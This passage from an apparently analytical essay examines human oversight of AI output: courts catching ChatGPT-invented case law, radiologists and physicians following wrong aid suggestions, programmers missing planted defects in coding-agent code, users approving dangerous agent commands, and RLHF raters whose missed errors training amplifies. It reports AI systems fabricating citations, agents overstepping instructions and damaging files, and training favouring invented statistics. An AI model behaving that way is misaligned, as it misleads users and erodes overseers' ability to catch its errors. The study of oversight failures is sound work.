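In court, the other side has a strong reason to check references. American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and an opponent has to read those decisions to answer the arguments. If a decision doesn't exist, the opponent gains an advantage by telling the judge. Databases of court decisions are also fairly complete, so a failed search is good evidence that a case is invented.

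*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem widely known. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury filed a document that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. The judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated items of case law in the matter.

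Avianca's lawyers had to look up the cited decisions to prepare their reply, so they would have discovered the problem even if the citations had looked normal. Their check did not depend on the quality of the fake or on suspicion, which in Levine's theory needs a trigger. They were therefore not necessarily more observant than peer reviewers.

Judges, who have no such stake in the outcome, can miss invented cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case from Georgia, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as often happens in American courts. The judge therefore received the text from someone whose job was to know the law, much as a peer reviewer receives a bibliography from people who are supposed to have read the works in it. The wife, who had something to lose, looked the cases up and pointed out on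 appeal that they did not exist. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the number had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to figures the company Vaquill took from Charlotin's page. Charlotin also has a commercial interest, because he developed an automatic reference checker from the database.

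The number of cases may have grown because lawyers and people representing themselves are filing more invented citations, because opponents and judges have become better at finding them, or because judges now write about them more often. Charlotin's database contains only cases that somebody noticed, sometimes late, and GPTZero's NeurIPS list contains only references that reviewers missed, so the two cannot show whether courts catch a larger share of invented references than conferences do. Finding out would require running a program like RefChecker on a random sample of court filings and counting how many of the invented citations the opponent or judge had already found.

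Relying on an opponent to catch invented decisions also has limits. Some litigants have no lawyer and may not know how to search for a decision, and sometimes only one side appears before the judge. When the opponent does find a fake, the court has to spend time on it instead of on the dispute. Lawyers also cannot avoid the problem just by switching to specialised research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading AI legal research tools, which search for documents before they answer, still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. It also describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

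## Doctors using a diagnostic aid that gives wrong answers

A diagnostic aid examines a scan or a recording and suggests a finding, and the doctor makes the final decision. Doctors use the aid for the help it gives when it is right, whereas lawyers look up an opponent's citations hoping to find something wrong. The artifact here is a wrong suggestion. It looks just like a right one, so the doctor can recognise it only by checking it against the scan or recording.

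### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in industrial plants and aircraft long before hospitals had AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that engineers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, but leave the operator to monitor it and do whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gradually loses the skill to do so, even though an emergency demands more skill than usual.

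Citing Mackworth's work on vigilance, Bainbridge also argued that nobody can watch for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, and that operators stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible, because the company installed the computer to do the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well. The paper recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

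Researchers now distinguish complacency, which means checking an automated system less than it needs, from automation bias, which means following the system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. A complacent radiologist might not open a scan that the software has marked as normal. A radiologist with automation bias might look at the scan but still base the diagnosis on the software's answer. Complacency is therefore a failure at the first of the four steps described earlier, whereas automation bias can also affect people who look in the right place.

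Researchers have usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If an aid is nearly always right, a busy doctor who checks it usually finds no error, and skipping the check usually does no harm, so the doctor learns to check less.

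### Mammograms with the wrong category

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. An aid suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

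| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions, but they also wrongly changed about 20% of the right ones. The very experienced group corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and wrongly changed 17.7% of the right ones. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), this group averaged more than 15 years of experience, and Dratsch was surprised that the aid misled even them.

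As the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out, the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no real AI was involved, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can compare right advice with wrong advice but can't compare either with no advice.

A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include readings without an aid. Nine readers judged brain scans from 20 cases, both with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they worked alone. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. That is encouraging, but 30 readings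 are too few to show that experience protects readers completely.

### Heart sounds and a failing aid

In both studies the aid was about as reliable at the end as it had been for most of the experiment. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an aid breaking down. The researchers collected the data in 2023 and 2024.

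The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified each as normal or abnormal. They also saw two graphs of each sound and could replay it as often as they liked. An aid recommended a classification for each recording. The researchers told everyone that the aid had been 96% accurate in testing, catching 97% of abnormal recordings and wrongly flagging 11% of normal ones. In fact, they had set its recommendations by hand so that it became less accurate with each block of ten recordings. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal.

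The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants to see the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other 24 first had to listen, classify the sound and say how confident they were. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers also measured how well people did without help.

| Block | Aid's accuracy | Aid's errors | Participants' final accuracy |
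|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.45% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.33% |

The paper shows the averages for the middle two blocks only in a graph. The participants' final answers got worse because the advice got worse. The recordings had not become harder, since unaided accuracy did not change significantly across the four blocks.

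The last block is the easiest to interpret because there were only two possible answers and the aid was always wrong. Participants were right exactly when they overruled it, so their accuracy shows that they accepted about 42% of its recommendations. The researchers had also added a clue by pairing each sound with the graphs of a different recording. A participant who realized the aid was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

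After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. Some of those 18 may not have noticed it during the experiment, because a direct question can suggest its own answer. The experiment had no comparison group whose aid stayed reliable, so nobody knows how many people would have reported a decline that hadn't happened.

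Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the doctor and the aid together do better than the aid alone, or if they do no worse than the doctor alone. In the first block, the participants did not beat the 90% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they did worse than doctors working without the aid.

### Why deciding first did not help

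Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, habitual judgment to make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

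*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known evidence that forcing works with AI. It compared three forcing designs with simply showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. Forcing significantly reduced how much people relied on the AI when it was wrong. But people tended to like and trust a design less the better they did with it, and forcing mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The participants were not doctors. Communications of the ACM reports that Buçinca's team recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

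In the heart-sound study, deciding before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who decided first scored 52.08%, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. This difference does not establish that deciding first does harm, because the two groups did about equally well over all four blocks and scores in the last block varied widely. The true effect in that block could be anywhere from 27 points worse to 2 points better, so any benefit there is probably small.

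These participants had listened to the recording and formed an opinion, as cognitive forcing requires, but some then gave it up. In the last block, everyone who changed an answer to match the aid changed it from right to wrong.

This may have been a reasonable thing to do, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right with probability *a*, that the aid is right with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a question with two answers, exactly one of them is right:

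odds that the aid is right = r / (1 − r) × (1 − a) / a

When the two disagree, a doctor who is right 75% of the time and believes the aid is right 96% of the time faces odds of 24 × 1/3, or 8 to 1, in the aid's favour. Unless the doctor is unusually sure about a particular recording, switching to the aid's answer is sensible. At the aid's true accuracy in the second block, 60%, the odds are 2 to 1 in the doctor's favour. Forcing gives the doctor an independent opinion, but it doesn't reveal that the aid's accuracy has changed.

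The doctor could have worked that out by counting disagreements. The same imaginary doctor would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate aid on about 2.7 recordings in ten. With the aid's real accuracy, the average number of disagreements would be:

| Block | Aid's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten | Of these, cases where the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 60% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
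| 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Three people in each group mentioned the decline without prompting. When asked directly, eight of those who had decided first reported it, compared with ten of the others. Those who decided first were well placed to notice it because they had just entered an answer they could compare with the aid's. But participants weren't told whether they had been right, so a disagreement alone didn't show them whether they or the aid had made the mistake.

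Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the aid. In the group that decided first, confidence in the initial answers fell although those answers were no less accurate. This confidence was clearly lower by the third block, while trust in the aid was not clearly lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants question their own judgment first. By the end of the experiment, however, average confidence and average trust had fallen by nearly the same amount, about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

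Cognitive forcing also failed in an experiment with 373 participants cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. The paper also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. That condition is hard to meet with heart sounds, because the only way to check the AI's answer is to listen to the recording and decide whether it is abnormal.

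In another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations of an AI's predictions did little to help clinicians when the predictions were systematically biased. The biased predictions alone lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and accuracy was 63.9% when explanations were included, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

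The form of a chatbot's answer can greatly affect how often doctors follow it when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians followed a chatbot's wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when it answered in its standard way, and about 30% of the time when it explained its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The list seems to have made the first item more convincing, although one might expect it to encourage doctors to consider alternatives.

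### How far the heart-sound result carries

The sample is a weakness. Of the 48 participants counted as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were supervised residents, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Few of the 48 were cardiologists. Accounting for work experience did not change the results, but with so few experienced doctors the study could easily have missed a real difference. The mammogram and aneurysm studies both found that experience helps, so experienced cardiologists might well have overruled the aid more often.

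The task was also artificial, because participants had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult, either of which might have exposed a false recommendation. In a clinic, a doctor may also eventually learn how the patient fared, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, even in a simplified experiment where they saw how each patient did with or without treatment.

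Other features of the laboratory probably made the job easier than it is in a clinic. Participants worked in a quiet room with no other tasks, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when other tasks competed for attention. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so errors were common. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, adds that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and doubts that a junior lawyer approving an AI agent's output fifty times a day would do better. But people in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, which weakens this argument.

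The most serious objection is that no real aid fails like this, with accuracy falling from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings. An aid that had stopped working would still be right about half the time on a question with two answers, so one that is always wrong would need an unusual fault, such as a software update that swapped the labels. The mismatched graphs also make the last block harder to interpret, and Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the graphs from that of the wrong recommendations.

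But in the second and third blocks, when the aid was right 60% and 50% of the time and the graphs matched the sounds, participants were already doing worse than they would have done alone. Those failures are easier to imagine in a hospital, for example after a change of microphone. A sudden drop in accuracy should be easier to notice than a slow decline, but these participants had only ten recordings at each accuracy level. A doctor who used the aid for months would have more evidence, but also more time to get used to trusting it.

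### When doctors do better with the aid

Other trials are more favourable to AI assistance. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, November 2026) reports on AI ECHO INSIGHT, a trial in which cardiologists reviewed draft reports on ultrasound scans of the heart. The AI's drafts were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard, reports became more consistent, and reading time may fall by about half. Results for chatbots are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes one randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and a later one in which it modestly improved their decisions about patient care.

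These results don't contradict the heart-sound study, because a doctor's average accuracy depends on how often the aid is right, just as a lie-catcher's accuracy depends on the share of honest messages.

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 75% of cases correctly. With the aid, the doctor's accuracy rises to 85% when the aid is right and falls to 40% when it is wrong.

| Aid's accuracy | Doctor alone | Doctor with the aid |
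|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 83% |
| 78% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 0% | 75% | 40% |

With an aid that is 95% accurate, the doctor correctly diagnoses about 78 more patients in every thousand, and a trial would rightly report a benefit. But the doctor becomes worse at catching the aid's mistakes. Of the 50 patients the aid gets wrong, the doctor now diagnoses 20 correctly instead of about 38 (assuming these cases are no harder than the others). If the aid's accuracy falls below 78%, the doctor would do better without it, but may have no way to tell when that happens.

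Real studies also find that clinicians are less accurate when the aid is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. A trial that reports only an overall average hides this gap, especially if the aid is wrong in only a few cases.

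Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), an AI gave a high probability to every one of 100 cases of a severely narrowed heart valve. Five cardiologists working without the AI missed or misclassified 20.6% of these cases, and their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease that is hard to recognise, and these errors persisted after the AI had indicated the right answer. Simply telling doctors to trust the aid less would make such errors more common.

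Doctors would do best to resist the aid only when it is wrong, but they often have little evidence for judging when that is. In AI ECHO INSIGHT, the cardiologists could not tell the AI's drafts from a person's.

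## Programmers checking the work of a coding agent

Unlike the doctors in the heart-sound study, a programmer can check a machine's work by running it. If a function should total a customer's charges, the programmer can enter some charges and see whether the total is right. Checking should therefore be easier than in medicine, as long as the programmer thinks to enter charges that would expose a mistake.

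A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer's tools. Given a goal in ordinary English, it reads the existing code, plans a change, edits files, runs the program and tries again if something fails. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites developer surveys in which 31% of respondents used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

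While the agent works, it may ask the programmer for permission, for example to delete a file or run a command. When it finishes, the programmer reads the changes and runs tests, small programs that compare the code's results with the expected ones. In a company, the changes then usually go to a colleague as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code.

### An experiment with hidden defects

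The refund defect described earlier comes from an experiment in which Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks in Python. For each task, participants asked an agent to write one function. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant received correct code in two tasks and code with a silent defect that passed the checks in two others. In two more, the code visibly failed the checks and came with a comment explaining what was wrong.

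Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable data. They had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Half of the solutions that initially passed the checks were wrong, so rarity can't explain the misses either.

In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was a poor guide to which code was sound.

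Skill in Python helped, though the beginner and advanced groups were small:

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Familiarity with chatbots helped the expert readers of AI-written articles because they had learned to recognize the style. Silent defects have no particular style, so a programmer must understand what the code does and what it was supposed to do in order to find them.

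Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went to repairing the defect and testing the repair. Tasks that took longer did not always have higher catch rates. The task with the lowest catch rate took 8.7 minutes on average, while the billing task, which had the highest, took 6.1.

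### Where the checking broke down

The billing task, which contained the refund defect, shows how easily people can check the wrong thing. The function also had to leave out cancelled charges, and the agent's version treated refunds the same way. A participant might have tried examples like these:

| Example | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
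| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second example is a sensible test of a real requirement, and a participant who ran it would reasonably feel reassured, but only the third exposes the fault. Asking the agent to check its code, as some participants did, might not have exposed it either.

Choosing what to test was the hardest part. In 35 of the 71 attempts, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and they fixed it in 26 of those (74%). They fixed it in only two of the other 36.

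The hardest defect was in a function that merged overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's version also merged classes that ran back to back, so a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became one class. Only one of 12 participants fixed it. Someone who tested two overlapping classes would have seen them merge correctly, and someone who tested back-to-back classes might have thought the result reasonable unless they checked the brief.

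Some participants also let the agent choose the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests. One participant who did find a defect had noticed a gap in the evidence: "The supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior."

After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first. They recognised what was wrong more often, although they did not check more frequently. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may account for some of the improvement. Programmers seldom get such prompt feedback at work, so the first-half figure may be closer to the share of silent defects they fix there.

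### Typing, gaze and heart rate

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' keystrokes and cursor movements, tracked their eyes with smart glasses and measured their heart rates with a watch. If any of these measures had shown whether a person was really checking, software could have used it to warn people when their attention lapsed.

The number of keystrokes and the distance the cursor moved did not distinguish successful checks from failed ones. When programmers fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. An employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore favour the wrong ones.

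The eye-movement results conflicted. Overall, participants' eyes paused on fewer spots per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed one. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the eyes paused on more spots during the successful attempt. The overall pattern probably reflected differences between people more than how carefully each person checked. Heart rate and breathing did not differ between successful and failed attempts, although signs of arousal fell as people settled into the session.

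People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence. The same 16 people rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they fixed the defect. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not necessarily check more than others.

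### After a visible failure

Levine would call a failed check a trigger for suspicion. Participants who met a silent defect immediately after a visible failure fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts (50%), but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful, but that a single success is enough to make them relax again.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 attempts came from six people, and chance could produce a result of one in 11 even if the true rate were as high as about 41%. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The paper's totals don't quite match, because it also reports that participants fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, not 13.

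The 9% is also suspiciously low, because participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that half of the session fixed 39% of the silent defects. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, and there is no obvious reason for it to fall far below that. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and it needs a larger experiment.

### How experienced developers do it

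The participants in that experiment were aged 19 to 35, mostly of intermediate skill, and worked on code that nobody would use. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents for their jobs, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

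These developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They restricted what it could touch, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. They reviewed the code afterwards, which they found hard because they had not written it and there was so much of it. If they asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so they had to read the code again.

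To keep up, the programmers assumed that an agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they knew little about the subject, they tended to trust the agent, a form of automation bias. One programmer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

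Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. For a throwaway prototype, they are surely right. Passing tests can also be strong evidence if the tests are thorough, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to read the code. But a reviewer who relies on tests alone cannot find a silent defect. Another developer, whose colleagues needed to know exactly how the code worked, reported reading and approving every line.

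### Approving the agent's actions

Reading the finished code doesn't reveal everything an agent did. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, which is why agents ask for permission first. In their survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. (The researchers had to discard 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too quick or otherwise suspect. One contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".)

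Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, so they do object to some things, though people may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

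To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on a coding project in a test environment. At some point, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
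|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six commands that the automated check allowed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

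Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not risking their own files, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused safe commands, so we don't know how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

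Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent went too far. Letting people write rules in advance worked even less well than asking them about each action. From their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants, because the user may just be tired.

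Sometimes an agent's request for approval doesn't contain the information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the request was uninformative. For example, an agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the request doesn't show what the script will do. Even an attentive reviewer could approve it without overlooking anything in it.

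In 80 of the reports, users had set the agent to run without asking permission. Many people do this at least some of the time. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that nearly half of active users of its command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

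An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves instead of relying on the check.

### A company that doubled its output

If people miss so many defects, companies that rely heavily on coding agents should be running into problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company and analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

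Monthly pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI and can't say how much of the rest AI caused. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

Human review became less common and less thorough over the same period:

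| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

But the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This is the best evidence against the view that missed defects were accumulating, because it comes from real work at a company where people had strong reason to undo changes that broke something.

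People also review AI-written code lightly in other settings. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI-written pull requests it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub had no recorded review, although somebody may still have read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the early-2024 rate. Comments on other code also fell, to 46%.

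### What a revert can miss

A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it:

share reverted = share defective × share of defects noticed × share of those undone

Suppose 4% of changes are defective, and colleagues notice half of the defective changes and revert half of those they notice. They then revert 1% of all changes. If 8% of changes were defective but colleagues noticed only a quarter of the defective ones, they would still revert 1%. If the number of changes also doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of unnoticed defects would rise from 20 to 120.

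Nothing suggests that this happened at the company, but the revert figures can't rule it out. A silent defect like the one in the billing task might go unnoticed until a customer complained about a missing refund. A developer would then probably fix only the line that handled refunds, which wouldn't count as a revert.

He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects, and they also looked at bug fixes. For a typical developer, the number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times, while the total number of pull requests grew 1.8 times. The AI's code may have needed more repairs, or AI may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. The count of bug fixes may also be inflated, because the researchers sorted pull requests largely by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

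A more direct test found no problem. Developers who submitted an AI-written pull request were more likely than usual to submit a bug fix within a week, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test covers only fixes by the same developer in the same part of the company's code within two weeks, so it would miss a fault that another developer found months later.

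*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a measure closer to missed defects, tracing known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. AI-written and human-written pull requests generally did not differ significantly in how often they introduced a bug. This supports He and colleagues, although this measure also counts only bugs that somebody found.

Human review may also never have caught many of the serious defects, in which case the company lost little by doing less of it. Or the automated reviews may have made up for the loss. The revert figures fit both explanations, and only a test with planted defects would show what the human reviewers were catching.

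Bugs that get past human reviewers also seem to be harder for an AI to find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the code was merged into the shared codebase, but only 64.2% of those they discovered afterwards.

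## Raters whose judgments train and test AI models

Developers pay people to compare a language model's answers, then use their choices to train the model. If these raters keep missing the same kind of fault, training can make it more common in everything the model writes, whereas a defect that a programmer misses stays in one program.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

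1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the best one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

Developers need the reward model because the third step involves far more answers than people could judge. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula:

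probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters choose answers A and B equally often, both get the same score. If they choose A 73% of the time, A scores one point higher. The scores reflect only what raters would choose, so an error that raters don't notice doesn't lower an answer's score.

### A fault that raters miss 60% of the time

Suppose a model sometimes supports its answers with an invented statistic, and raters miss the invention 60% of the time. They compare an answer that contains one with an answer that is otherwise just as good. Raters who catch the fault always choose the sound answer. Those who miss it think the faulty answer is better researched, and choose it 90% of the time. The share of comparisons that the faulty answer wins is:

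0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 54%

The reward model will therefore score the faulty answer higher by ln(0.54 / 0.46), or 0.16 points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what ideal training would do with such a gap. If answers differ only in whether they contain the fault, their formula becomes:

odds of a faulty answer after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

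Here β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If 10% of the model's answers contained the fault before training, the share afterwards would be:

| How the fault looks to raters who miss it | Faulty answer wins | Score gap | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than a sound answer | 54% | +0.16 | 20% | 36% | 73% |
| The same as a sound answer | 30% | −0.85 | 0.2% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

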